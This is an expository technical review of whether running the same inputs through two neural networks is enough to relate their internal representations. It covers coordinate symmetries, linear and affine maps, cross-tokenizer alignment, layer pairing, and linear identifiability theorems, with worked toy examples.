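# Whether shared inputs are enough to relate two models' internal representations

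## What it means to relate two models through the same inputs

Researchers often compare the insides of two neural networks by running the same texts or images through both, recording the numbers each one computes along the way, and treating the two records as descriptions of the same things. They use these records to estimate how similar the networks are, translate one network's internal states into the other's, and reuse in one network tools built for the other.

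The method assumes, as Maiorca (2026) states in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, that two models may hold the same content in incompatible coordinates, and that knowing which items correspond anchors one set of coordinates to the other. Maiorca counts identical inputs as the strongest correspondence. The testable claim is that shared inputs are enough to relate the internal representations of two models.

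### Activations, layers and tokens

A network computes its output in steps called layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each entry, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. That result is the layer's activation for the input. Each entry in the activation comes from one unit, or neuron, and each possible list of entries is a point in the layer's representation space, which many papers call its latent space. A layer with 4,096 units has a 4,096-dimensional representation space.

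A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for every token at every layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which these activations form the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer adds to. A single sentence produces a grid of vectors, so anyone comparing two models has to pick a layer and a position in each.

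### Why two training runs give different coordinates

Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same design on the same data end with different weights and give the same input different internal coordinates. Maiorca illustrates this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, trained five times on images of handwritten digits. Fitting a separate two-dimensional projection to each run's internal space shows the same clusters of digits in almost the same arrangement, but applying the first run's projection to the other four spaces shows the digits jumbled together.

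Some of this difference comes only from the order of the units. Suppose a hidden layer has two units with activations 5 and 2, and the next layer multiplies them by weights 3 and 1 and adds the results to get 17. If we swap the two units along with their outgoing weights, the activations become 2 and 5 and the weights become 1 and 3, so the output is still 17. The two networks give the same output for every input, even though their activations differ.

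Swapping units is a special case of a change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace the activation h by Mh and the next layer's weights W by WM⁻¹. The next layer then computes WM⁻¹Mh, which equals Wh, as before. This works for every invertible M only if no nonlinear function is applied between M and M⁻¹. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes of coordinates still work when there is one. For ReLU, a common function that sets negative numbers to zero, these are only reorderings of the units combined with positive rescalings of each. They checked this on a small image classifier by transforming one layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. Accuracy fell much less after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

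The residual stream of a transformer is a different case, because the layers write to it by addition. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that without further constraints one could re-express it in any basis. Normalisation narrows the choice by rescaling each activation to a standard length before a layer reads it. The linear step that follows can then compensate for a rotation combined with a uniform change of scale, and little else.

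None of this proves that two separately trained networks differ *only* by such a change. Godfrey and colleagues also tested that, by joining the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a small fitted layer, a method called stitching. When that layer could only reorder and rescale units, the stitched network lost less than about 10% accuracy at most layers. A general linear layer did clearly better, so one network's units are not simply the other's, reordered and rescaled.

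### Paired activations and three kinds of map

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual set-up, in which both models receive the same N inputs. The first model's activations form a matrix X, with one row for each input and one column for each unit. The second model's activations form a matrix Y, which also has N rows but may have a different number of columns. Row 7 of X and row 7 of Y come from the same input, so they are paired activations.

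The next step is to look for a rule that turns the rows of X into the rows of Y. A rotation multiplies X by a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, which preserves all distances and angles. Here "rotation" also includes reflections and reorderings of units. A linear map multiplies X by a general matrix A, which may stretch and shear the space. An affine map also adds the same constant vector b to every row, giving XA + b. Each kind includes the one before it. Researchers fit rotations with the orthogonal Procrustes method, which finds the Q that makes XQ as close as possible to Y in total squared error. They usually fit linear and affine maps by ordinary regression, which minimises the same error.

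A toy case has three inputs, a model A with two units, and three versions of a model B:

| Input | Model A | B as a rotation of A | B as a linear map of A | B as an affine map of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (4, 3) | (14, 3) |
| dog | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (2, 3) | (12, 3) |
| truck | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (−4, −2) | (6, −2) |

The rotation is a quarter turn that sends (x, y) to (−y, x), so cat and dog stay about 1.4 apart, as they were in A. The linear map sends (x, y) to (2x, x + y), which puts them 2 apart. The affine map applies the same linear map and then adds 10 to the first number.

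Now suppose someone has only the numbers and wants to recover the rule. A linear map between two-dimensional spaces has four unknown entries, and each input gives two equations. Cat and dog determine the map, so truck can be used to test it. An affine map has six unknowns, and the three inputs give six equations, so it will fit perfectly even if model B's activations are random numbers. A perfect affine fit on these three inputs is therefore no evidence that the models are related, which is why careful studies test a map on inputs that weren't used to fit it.

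The same problem arises in full-size models, and it feeds a dispute, which Klabunde and colleagues recount, about which kind of map should count. Raghu and colleagues argued that a comparison should ignore any invertible linear change, since the next layer could always undo it. Kornblith and colleagues replied that when a layer has more units than there are inputs, ignoring all such changes makes all full-rank representations equivalent, and that linear changes affect training. They preferred to ignore only rotations. Both sides have a point, because Raghu and colleagues were considering what a network could compute, while Kornblith and colleagues were considering what training tends to produce and what a finite set of inputs can show.

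### Early history

The idea came from neuroscience, where nobody could say which unit of a computer model should match which point in a brain scan. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, avoided the problem by measuring how different the responses to each pair of stimuli are, in the brain and in the model, and comparing the two tables of differences. This method needs shared stimuli but no map between units and scan points. Hyperalignment, which Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) review in *Hyperalignment*, does fit a map, using a Procrustes rotation to bring each person's responses to the same stimuli into a common space. In machine learning, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, joined part of one image classifier to part of another. When one network's activations were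 fed unchanged into the other, the error rate exceeded 99%. With a learned linear layer in between, the error rate for two networks trained on the same images was between 43% and 50%, depending on depth, compared with 43% for the intact network. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of one design from different random starts and paired each unit with its most correlated partner in another copy. The best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3, and groups of units often spanned the same subspace without matching one to one. Later work makes stronger claims. Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, reports that a partial correspondence between data sets is enough to translate between spaces or to describe both by their similarity to shared anchor inputs. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds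 that models converge on one representation of the world even when they learn from different kinds of data.

### What interpretability research carries across

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a model stand for. Each result takes effort to produce and is tied to the coordinates of one layer in one model.

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in an activation. It is usually a single direction, w. Each entry of the activation is multiplied by the matching entry of w and the products are added up, and a high total means that the concept is present. Researchers fit the probe on labelled examples, such as true and false statements.

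A steering vector is a vector added to an activation while the model is running to change what the model does, for instance to make it talk about dogs. Murphy and Brostow replace the activation h with h + αrv, where v is a direction of length one, r is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α sets the strength.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary. Researchers call these vectors features and label each one by looking at the inputs that activate it. A dictionary can hold many thousands of features, so labelling them again for every new model takes a lot of work.

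If shared inputs do relate two models, then labels, probes and steering vectors made for one can be used on the other. We can also look for what changed between a model and its retrained successor by matching the representations they have in common and treating any that remain unmatched as candidates for the change. If the matching is bad, the unmatched representations are partly an artefact of it.

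Even with an exact map between two models, a vector can translate differently depending on whether it is used to read activations or to change them. In the toy case, the probe w = (1, 0) on model A reads only the first number. It scores cat 2, dog 1 and truck −2, which separates animals from vehicles. In the linear version of model B, the probe that gives the same scores is (0.5, 0), but adding (1, 0) to an activation in A corresponds to adding (2, 1) in B. Under the rotation, both the probe and the added vector become (0, 1), which is one practical reason to hope that rotations are enough.

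### Four premises

The claim that shared inputs are enough breaks down into four premises, each of which can fail while the others hold.

1. Pairing: the same input puts the two models into states that are counterparts.
2. Simple map: a rotation, linear map or affine map relates the two spaces.
3. Coverage: the chosen inputs determine that map.
4. Meaning: what researchers carry across the map keeps its meaning on inputs outside the chosen set.

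Pairing two models' representations by input seems simple for image classifiers that each produce one vector per picture. It is harder for language models. If one model has a single token for a surname and the other splits it into three, it is unclear which of the three states to pair with the single token's state, and the first two come before the end of the name. A wrong choice produces a poor fit, which a researcher may mistake for a disagreement between the models.

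The second premise specifies a simple map because, as Lenc and Vedaldi observe, some map to the second representation always exists if the first is invertible, namely one that recovers the image and then runs the second network on it. Such a map would do all the computation itself and reveal nothing about shared structure. When no simple map exists, the error on held-out inputs stays high no matter how many inputs are used for fitting. More often the failure is partial. When Lenc and Vedaldi stitched in a network trained to recognise places instead of objects, its first layer worked as well as the original, at 43% error, but at the fifth layer the error rose to 65%. The two networks therefore shared their early processing much more than their late processing.

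Insufficient coverage is harder to notice. Suppose the shared inputs in the toy case were only cat, at (2, 1), and lion, at (4, 2). Both lie on one line through the origin, so any linear map that is correct for cat is also correct for lion. Infinitely many linear maps therefore fit both inputs perfectly but send truck to different points. Testing on held-out inputs from the same narrow pool doesn't reveal the problem, because all of these maps would also be correct for a tiger at (6, 3). The problem appears only when a later use depends on a direction in which the shared inputs never varied.

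If every animal in the shared photographs stands on grass, a direction that tracks animals in one model may line up with a direction that tracks grass in the other, and a map fitted on those photographs will pair them with a small error. A probe transferred through that map would still be labeled "animal", but it would track grass and so fail on a photograph of a cat on a sofa. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues raise a similar concern about representational similarity analysis, arguing that it can lead to incorrect inferences about mechanism when the stimuli are complex. A steering vector can also fail if it maps to a direction that varies with the concept in the second model but that later layers barely use. Adding the vector then changes the activation but has little effect on the output.

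## Pairing internal states when models split text differently

Two language models may split the same text differently because they have different tokenizers, the fixed procedures that cut text into tokens. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) gives the example of the year 1989, which may be one token in one model and two, "198" and "9", in another. The second model then has an extra activation for the year, which shifts its later activations by one position. If the year starts at position 10 in both models, the next word is at position 11 in the first and 12 in the second. Pairing activations by position would match that word in the first model with the "9" in the second, and each further mismatch can add to the shift.

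The easiest approach is to compare only models that accept the same tokens. *NinaXander* (2026), which tries to join two frozen language models, feeds one token sequence to both and pairs their activations at each position. This is possible when a model family reuses an existing tokenizer, as Meta's OPT models did with GPT-2's (*TokSuite*, 2025). Most pairs of models that researchers want to compare don't share a tokenizer, so comparing them requires an algorithm to align their tokens.

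### Growing windows until the text matches

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. Their algorithm keeps a pointer in each model's token sequence and works from left to right.

1. Skip tokens without content, such as whitespace and special markers.
2. Turn the current token of each model back into text. If the two texts match, pair the activations and move both pointers on by one.
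3. If they differ, open a window at each pointer and add the next token to the window with the shorter text. Repeat until both windows give the same text.
4. Pair the activations at the last token of each window, discard the others in the windows, and move both pointers past them.
5. If the windows can't grow any further, stop and keep the pairs found so far.

For 1989, the algorithm compares "1989" with "198", which don't match. The second model's window has the shorter text, so the algorithm extends it to include "9". The texts now match, and the algorithm pairs the first model's activation at "1989" with the second model's activation at "9".

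The last token is the natural choice because each token's activation in these models can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The activation at "198" would therefore be the same for 1981 and 1989, and only the activation at "9" can reflect the whole year.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the algorithm on 1,000 texts from a data set that is half web pages and half chat logs. It aligned 992 texts for Llama and Qwen and 991 for the other pair. Of the 17 failures, 14 were chat texts and 14 contained special characters. Typographic quotation marks appeared in nine of them, and others had emoji, arrows or the box-drawing characters that programs use to format output. A few were in Korean or Chinese. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that such rare failures won't cause them to miss important features, since similar content appears elsewhere in their 100 million paired activations.

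That is reasonable for common content, but window lengths are more informative than the success rate. The windows have no maximum length, so a text counts as aligned even if one window covers a whole paragraph and yields a single pair.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports those lengths for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Its version closes a window only when all four models' texts match, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and Unicode form. It also limits each window to 16 tokens. If the texts still differ by then, it drops the rest of the chunk and moves to the next one.

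Of 11,505 chunks of English educational web text, 11,496 aligned completely. The run produced 4.0 million windows, and 93.0% of them contained one token in every model. Windows averaged 1.05 to 1.08 tokens, depending on the model, and only two reached 16. Keeping only each window's last activation therefore discarded about 5% to 7% of the activations in the windows. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that the vocabularies of different tokenizer families often overlap by more than 60%. The share of single-token windows is much higher, which makes sense if the shared tokens include most of the common words.

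Seven of the nine failures came from Khmer, Hebrew and Lao text. Some tokenizers store an unfamiliar character as several bytes, and a token may hold only some of them. Decoding that token gives a placeholder symbol, which can't match the other models' text until the remaining bytes are decoded. A run of these characters soon exceeds 16 tokens. The other two failures came from 17-digit strings in article identifiers, because the Qwen and Gemma tokenizers use one token per digit. Of the 168 windows that closed with eight or more tokens, 136 were also runs of digits.

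The algorithm loses little text overall, but the losses are very uneven. They hardly matter for a comparison based on English prose, but in a study of arithmetic or Khmer, the algorithm would drop or compress much of the relevant text. For example, a long number may yield only one pair of internal states, however many digits it has.

### Other ways to pair, and what they discard

Researchers can avoid token matching by averaging each model's activations over a text and pairing the two averages. Averaging discards word order and anything that happens at only a few positions. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) computed an alignment score at every token of a response. Inserting the phrase "Let me recall what I know" made the score jump at that phrase. A single score for the averaged text would hide this jump.

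In *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging*, Roy, Roy and colleagues (2026) set out to build one code-analysis model from the layers of several others, including UniXcoder and CodeBERT, which have different tokenizers. They ran 5,000 code samples through both models, averaged the activations at each layer and fitted a linear map from one set of averages to the other. The error was below 0.005 in layers 0 to 6, but reached 0.090 in layer 10 and 0.167 in the final layer, layer 11. The automatic search that chose layers for the combined model never picked a mapped UniXcoder layer, even where the error was very small.

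One possible reason is that Roy and colleagues fitted the maps to averages but applied them to individual tokens in a running model. Averages tend to vary less than single activations, so it is easier to get a low error on them. Roy and colleagues suspect a deeper difference in how the models represent code. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, particularly as the two models also had different training objectives.

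**Re-encoding token by token.** *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) passes stored attention states from one model, the sharer, to another, the receiver. The method turns each receiver token back into text and runs the sharer's tokenizer on that text alone. If this gives several pieces, it keeps the longest. With 1989 split into "198" and "9", it would keep "198", so the state paired with the year could not distinguish 1989 from 1981. Fu, Min and colleagues also tried keeping the first piece, which gave identical alignments for more than 80% of sequences. That agreement is weak evidence that either rule finds a true counterpart, since both would keep "198" here.

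*Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) uses **character spans**, the positions where each token starts and ends in the original string, and cuts the text only where the cut would not split a token in either model. If one tokenizer splits "formula" into "for", "m" and "ula" and the other splits it into "form" and "ula", the only cut inside the word comes after "form". Such a segmentation always exists, but in the worst case the whole text is one segment. *CSD* (2026) uses a similar method and marks unmatched stretches as invalid, so an odd symbol need not make the rest of the text unusable. With either method, a researcher still has to choose how to represent a segment with several tokens, either by keeping the last token's activation or by averaging the activations.

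Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues (2026), in *Swarm Telepathy*, object that Fu and colleagues' method drops tokens that may matter. They keep every token in both models and give up one-to-one pairs. Their translator builds each receiver state by attending to the sender's tokens, and it uses character spans to assign those tokens positions in the receiver's sequence. A sender token whose midpoint lies a fraction f of the way through receiver token n gets position n + f − 0.5. Suppose "1989" is token 10 in the receiver, and the sender splits it into "198" and "9". Their midpoints are 0.375 and 0.875 of the way through "1989", so they get positions 9.875 and 10.375. A receiver token can use only sender tokens that end no later than it does, which keeps later text out of its state.

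Letting the translator learn which sender tokens to combine discards nothing in advance, but it makes the result harder to interpret. The translator has about 300 million parameters and also gets the receiver's own tokens. Its success shows that the receiver's states can be recovered from the sender's states and those tokens together, but not that a rotation or a linear map relates the two spaces.

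A researcher could keep only words that are one token in every tokenizer. In Ognev and colleagues' English data, this would keep most of the pairs but remove many long numbers, rare names and technical terms, so the resulting map would be untested on them. Some effects of tokenization would also remain, because the activation at a single-token word depends on earlier words, which the models may have split differently.

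### Matched text and matched computation

*TiTok* (2025), which transfers token-level scores between models, calls its alignment "conceptually error-free" because both tokenizations cover the same string. That description is fair for matching text, but activations also depend on the computation that produced them, and two models can process the same string differently.

At the bottom of the network, the first model's vector for "1989" represents the whole year, while the second model's vector for "9" represents only a digit. The two can become counterparts only after attention has moved information from "198" to "9". Assuming that the last token captures the meaning of the whole window is therefore fair in the middle of a network but poor in the first layer. Jiralerspong and Bricken, who use middle layers, describe this assumption as a "hope", while Ognev and colleagues state it as a fact.

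Pairing states from late layers is a problem because these layers prepare the prediction of the next token, which may differ between the two models. If the next word is "formula", one model has to predict "for" and the other "form". This happens even when the current word is a single token in both.

The results of *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) are consistent with this account. The paper fitted affine maps between the final activations of independently trained language models, and the mapped activations still worked for classification and sometimes for generating text. Success depended on tokenizer compatibility and source model size, and the effect appeared only in the last one or two layers. The paper concludes that the models share an output space, and that this is not evidence of shared reasoning.

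We can isolate the effect of splitting by testing a single model. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) describes a test that splits each of the 1,000 most common English words in 50 random ways and measures how far the activation at the last token moves from its usual value, after scaling both activations to length one. The weights and the word stay the same, so only the split can cause the movement. Random splits probably overstate the effect, since they rarely appear in training. Repeating the test with splits from a second model's tokenizer would give a useful baseline for errors between models.

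Who wrote the shared text can matter too. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle* found that a model's activations go through distinct phases as it generates a response, and that these phases disappear when a different model processes the same response. Two models processing identical text are therefore in different situations if one of them generated it.

### Start tokens and chat templates

Some models place a special start token before every text and often direct a lot of attention to it. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) reports that models switched to Qwen2's special tokens, which don't include a start token, had to relearn where to direct that attention. Without a start token, the first ordinary word may take over its role, which would make that word a bad match for the same word in another model.

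This could explain why Jiralerspong and Bricken found Qwen activations up to ten times the median length, especially at the first position. An error ten times as long counts a hundred times as much in a least-squares fit, so a few such activations could distort a map. They excluded any activation more than twice the median length in its batch.

Chat models also wrap each message in a template, with markers that show who is speaking. The window algorithms skip special markers. Fu and colleagues instead pad the shorter template until both have the same length, arguing that template tokens carry no meaning. Padding aligns the positions but doesn't give each template token a counterpart in the other template. These positions may still matter, because a model begins its answer at the end of the template. A researcher who wants to read or change an activation there needs pairs from that position,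 which ordinary text doesn't provide.

### Which layer to pair with which

Even with the tokens matched, the two models may have different numbers of layers. Fu and colleagues considered two rules for pairing layers. Terminal alignment pairs the last layer with the last, the second-to-last with the second-to-last, and so on. Depth-normalised alignment pairs each layer with the layer in the other model that is closest in relative depth, where layer i of a model with L layers, counted from 0, has relative depth i/(L − 1).

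The rules can produce very different pairings. For models with 16 and 28 layers, terminal alignment pairs layer 5 of the smaller model with layer 17 of the larger and leaves the larger model's first 12 layers unpaired. Depth-normalised alignment pairs layer 5 with layer 9. Fu and colleagues chose terminal alignment because it worked slightly better in their experiments. Alabdulkareem and colleagues divide each model's layers into the same number of consecutive groups and translate group by group, which avoids pairing individual layers.

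*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) supports relative depth as a starting point, though only as a rough guide. It compared which texts are close together in each layer's activations, and found strong agreement between layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and between Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40. Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42, so the second pair is at nearly the same relative depth, but the first pair is about a third of the way up Llama and halfway up Gemma.

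The choice of layers also affects how similar the models appear. Ognev and colleagues measured how much of the variation in one model's activations they could reconstruct from another model's features. With the same training set-up, the average was 0.652 at about half depth and 0.602 at about 85% depth. Trying many layer pairs and reporting the best one also raises the score, even if the pairs differ only by chance.

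### How much tokenizer mismatch costs

Alabdulkareem and colleagues provide the most useful recent comparison. They sent states from Qwen3-4B to three receivers, using their own translator and two earlier methods that they adapted to work across tokenizers. They averaged the scores over 17 benchmarks.

| Receiver | Linear map computed in one step | Earlier trained translator | Alabdulkareem and colleagues |
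|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59.9 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 41.0 | 47.3 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.5 | 43.5 | 63.5 |

Transfer gets worse as the models become less related, but differences between tokenizers can't explain most of the decline for the two earlier methods. The linear map lost 19 points between the two Qwen receivers, whose tokenizers are very similar, and only another 10 or 11 when the receiver was Llama. The receivers also differ in ability, which affects the scores however well the transfer works.

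Two other studies find that tokenizers matter, though neither compares activations between models. *TokenPrint* (2026) identifies related models by token-based fingerprints. Sharing a tokenizer makes these fingerprints more similar but doesn't fully explain their similarity. Among 16 Qwen models with the same core vocabulary, the fingerprints still separated model lineages better than chance. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) studied how closely a multilingual model's representations of two languages agree. Tokenizers that gave more vocabulary to those languages produced closer agreement, and the resulting improvement in model quality explained little of that gain.

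As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have changed only the tokenizer and measured how well two models' activations match. *TokSuite* already trained suitable models to study their behaviour. They differ only in their tokenizers, and tokens that appear in several vocabularies were given the same starting vectors. Fitting maps between these models, separately for single-token and longer windows, would show how much of the mismatch comes from tokenization.

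## When two models must share a representation up to a linear map

Researchers usually test the second premise, that a simple map relates the two spaces, by fitting a map and measuring its error. For the last layer, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) also proved, in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, that an invertible linear map must relate two models' activations if the models belong to a certain family and give exactly the same output probabilities for every input. The family includes GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and many image classifiers. Their theorem is an identifiability result, meaning that a model's input-output function determines its representation, up to a stated class of transformations.

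### Models that score outputs with an inner product

Each model in this family consists of two functions. The embedding f turns an input x into a vector f(x) with M entries. In a language model, x is the text so far and f(x) is the activation just before the last linear step, so f contains all the earlier layers. The unembedding g turns each possible output y into a vector g(y), also with M entries. A language model's outputs are the tokens in its vocabulary, and g is a table with one row per token.

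To score an output, the model multiplies the matching entries of f(x) and g(y) and adds up the products. This inner product, f(x)·g(y), is the output's logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(z)), where the sum runs over every possible output z.

We can extend the earlier toy case to fit this form. Suppose models A and B predict the next word after "cat", "dog" or "truck", and the only options are "purrs", "barks" and "drives". Model A's unembeddings for these words are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Model B's are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0).

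| Input | Activation in A | Activation in B | Logits for purrs, barks, drives (both models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | (4, 3) | 4, 3, 0 |
| dog | (1, 2) | (2, 3) | 2, 3, 0 |
| truck | (−2, 0) | (−4, −2) | −4, −2, 0 |

The models have different activations and unembeddings but the same logits, and therefore the same probabilities. The map that sends (x, y) to (2x, x + y) turns A's activations into B's. The theorem shows that such a map must exist.

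### The proof

The theorem needs one technical assumption, the diversity condition. It concerns the vectors obtained by subtracting the unembedding of a reference output y₀ from those of all the other outputs. The condition holds if these difference vectors span all M dimensions and the activations f(x) do too. This takes at least M + 1 outputs. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and activations in its smallest version have 768 entries, so it has more than enough outputs. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 units in its last layer has at most nine independent differences, so it can't meet the condition.

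Write f and g for model A, and f′ and g′ for model B. Suppose B meets the diversity condition and both models give the same probabilities for every input.

1. In model A, divide the probability of an output y by the probability of y₀. The sums in the denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. Model B has the same probabilities and so the same ratio. Therefore f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)) for every x and y.
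3. Choose M outputs whose difference vectors in B are linearly independent, and make those vectors the columns of a square matrix L′. Make A's difference vectors for the same outputs the columns of L. The M equations from step 2 now read Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. L′ is invertible because its columns are independent. So f′(x) = Tf(x), where T = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ. Neither L nor L′ depends on the input, so the same T works for every x.
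5. Choose M inputs whose activations in B are linearly independent. T produces all of them from A's activations, which a matrix of rank below M couldn't do, so T is invertible.

In the toy case, L′ is the identity matrix and Lᵀ sends (x, y) to (2x, x + y), which is the map we already had.

The map is linear only because log-ratios of probabilities are linear in the activation at the model's last step. The proof does not depend on how networks learn, and it does not use paired activations. T depends only on the two tables of unembeddings, so if the outputs were equal, a researcher could compute T without running either model. The two spaces are related because the outputs agree on all inputs, which is a much stronger assumption than having some inputs in common.

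T can also be any invertible matrix, including one that stretches and shears, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a rotation. The unembedding differences transform by the inverse transpose of T, as probes did in the toy case, because both are applied to activations.

### What the theorem requires of real models

Besides diversity, the theorem has four requirements:

- The two models give equal probabilities to every output on every input.
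- They have the same set of outputs.
- Their last-layer activations have the same number of entries.
- The comparison concerns the last layer only.

The models can differ in any other way, including depth and architecture. But most pairs of language models that researchers want to compare don't meet all of these requirements, and many meet none.

Many models cannot reach exact equality, even in principle. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) points out that two models would have equal outputs if both matched the true distribution of text perfectly, but that a fixed M limits which distributions a model can express. Softmax also gives every sequence some probability, even though many never occur in real text.

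Two models with different tokenizers don't meet the requirement on outputs. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a version of their theory holds for the tokens that the two vocabularies share, under suitable conditions on the probabilities. Those conditions could be hard to meet. If one model has a single token for "1989" and the other splits it into "198" and "9", they can assign different probabilities to the shared token "198" even if they assign the same probability to every text.

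Roeder and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in four released versions of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and computed how strongly each pair of models' activations correlate after the best linear maps. The correlation was much higher in the last layer than in three earlier layers. This fits the theorem and *Ventriloquist LLMs*, where affine maps worked only in the last layer or two. But the four models differ in width and don't have equal outputs, so the result doesn't test the theorem. Roeder and colleagues also trained small networks to match patches of the same image, and found that linear similarity rose with the amount of training data and with network width, from 64 to 8,192 units. So trained models may come closer to the theorem's conclusion as they get better, even though they never satisfy its assumptions.

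### Models of different widths

Marconato and colleagues removed two of the restrictions, equal width and diversity, by looking only at the part of an activation that affects the output. They projected the space spanned by the differences between unembeddings onto the space spanned by the activations. The result, which we can call the effective subspace, contains every part of an activation that can change a probability. The unembeddings have a matching subspace of the same dimension.

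Marconato and colleagues proved that two models have the same output distribution if and only if, on these subspaces, one invertible linear map relates their activations, another relates their unembedding differences, and the two maps together preserve all the inner products. Outside the subspaces, the models can differ in any way.

For example, suppose that a model has activations (a, b, c) and that the third entry of every unembedding is 0. Then c doesn't affect the output. A model with only two units could give the same probabilities, and its activations would be a linear function of a and b. But c could be a², or a code for the language of the text, and the smaller model need not contain anything like it. A probe that reads c would work well on the larger model but might have no counterpart in the smaller one. The two models are partially aligned, since an exact linear map relates the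 directions that affect the output but the other directions are unconstrained.

The result also limits when models of different widths can have the same output distributions, because their effective subspaces must then have equal dimension. If a model with 4,096 units meets the diversity condition, its effective subspace has 4,096 dimensions, so no model with 2,048 units can have exactly the same output distributions.

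Marconato and colleagues then asked which linear properties carry over between models with the same distribution. For example, in some models, a linear function of the activation at the end of a text predicts the odds of "yes" against "no" that the model would give if the next question were "Is the text written in English?" They proved that either all models with the same distribution have this property or none do, provided the directions involved lie inside the effective subspaces. The guarantee for parallel directions is weaker. If the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model's unembeddings, the steps are guaranteed to be parallel in another model with the same distribution only within that model's effective subspace.

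This is encouraging for probes, but it applies only to concepts that the model could report in its next token, and it still assumes that the two distributions are identical.

### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

No two separately trained models have identical outputs, so the theorem's practical value depends on what happens when outputs are close. The standard measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input x, it is the average of the logarithm of p(y | x)/p′(y | x) over all outputs y, weighted by p(y | x). It is zero only when the distributions are equal. Training a language model to predict the next token amounts to reducing the KL divergence between the data's distribution and the model's.

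Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their activations. Their construction works in two or more dimensions.

1. Give all of model A's unembeddings the same length ρ, pointing in different directions. Let each input's activation point more nearly towards the unembedding of its correct label than towards any other.
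2. Build model B by permuting the unembeddings, so that some labels trade places.
3. Move each activation along with its label, keeping its length and its angle to the label's unembedding.
4. Let ρ grow while the activations stay as they are.

As ρ grows, both models put nearly all the probability on the correct label, so the KL divergence between them goes to zero. But the activations don't change with ρ, so they still don't match.

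Four labels in two dimensions are enough to show this. Suppose each label has one photograph, whose activation has length 1 and points in the same direction as the label's unembedding. Model B swaps truck and ship.

| Photograph | Activation in A | Activation in B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| truck | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| ship | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

A linear map that fixes (1, 0) and (0, 1) fixes every point, so it cannot also swap truck and ship. Yet the two models' outputs hardly differ. For the truck photograph, cat is the least likely label under A and dog is the least likely under B, while truck and ship each have the same probability in both models. The KL divergence is 0.13 at ρ = 3 and about 0.0005 at ρ = 10, where both models give each correct label a probability of 99.99%.

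Even after the swap, the direction (1, 1) separates the animals from the vehicles in both models, so a probe for that distinction would transfer unchanged. But suppose the cat and ship photographs are in black and white and the other two are in colour. In A, the direction (1, −1) separates the black-and-white photographs from the colour ones. In B, the black-and-white photographs lie at opposite ends of one axis and the colour photographs at opposite ends of the other, so no linear probe can separate them. Two models can therefore receive the same inputs and give nearly the same answers, but differ in which concepts a linear probe can detect.

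Permuting more labels destroys more of the structure. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001 as ρ increased from 3 to 18. The mean canonical correlation is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of activations and 0 when they are linearly unrelated. It stayed at or below 0.001 throughout the simulation.

The gap between the theorems comes from step 1 of the proof. The linear map depends on log-ratios of probabilities, and a ratio between two very unlikely outputs matters as much as any other. The KL divergence weights each output by its probability, so those ratios barely affect it. When a next-token distribution has a handful of plausible tokens and tens of thousands of implausible ones, two models can disagree on many of these ratios and still have a small KL divergence.

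### The same thing in trained image classifiers

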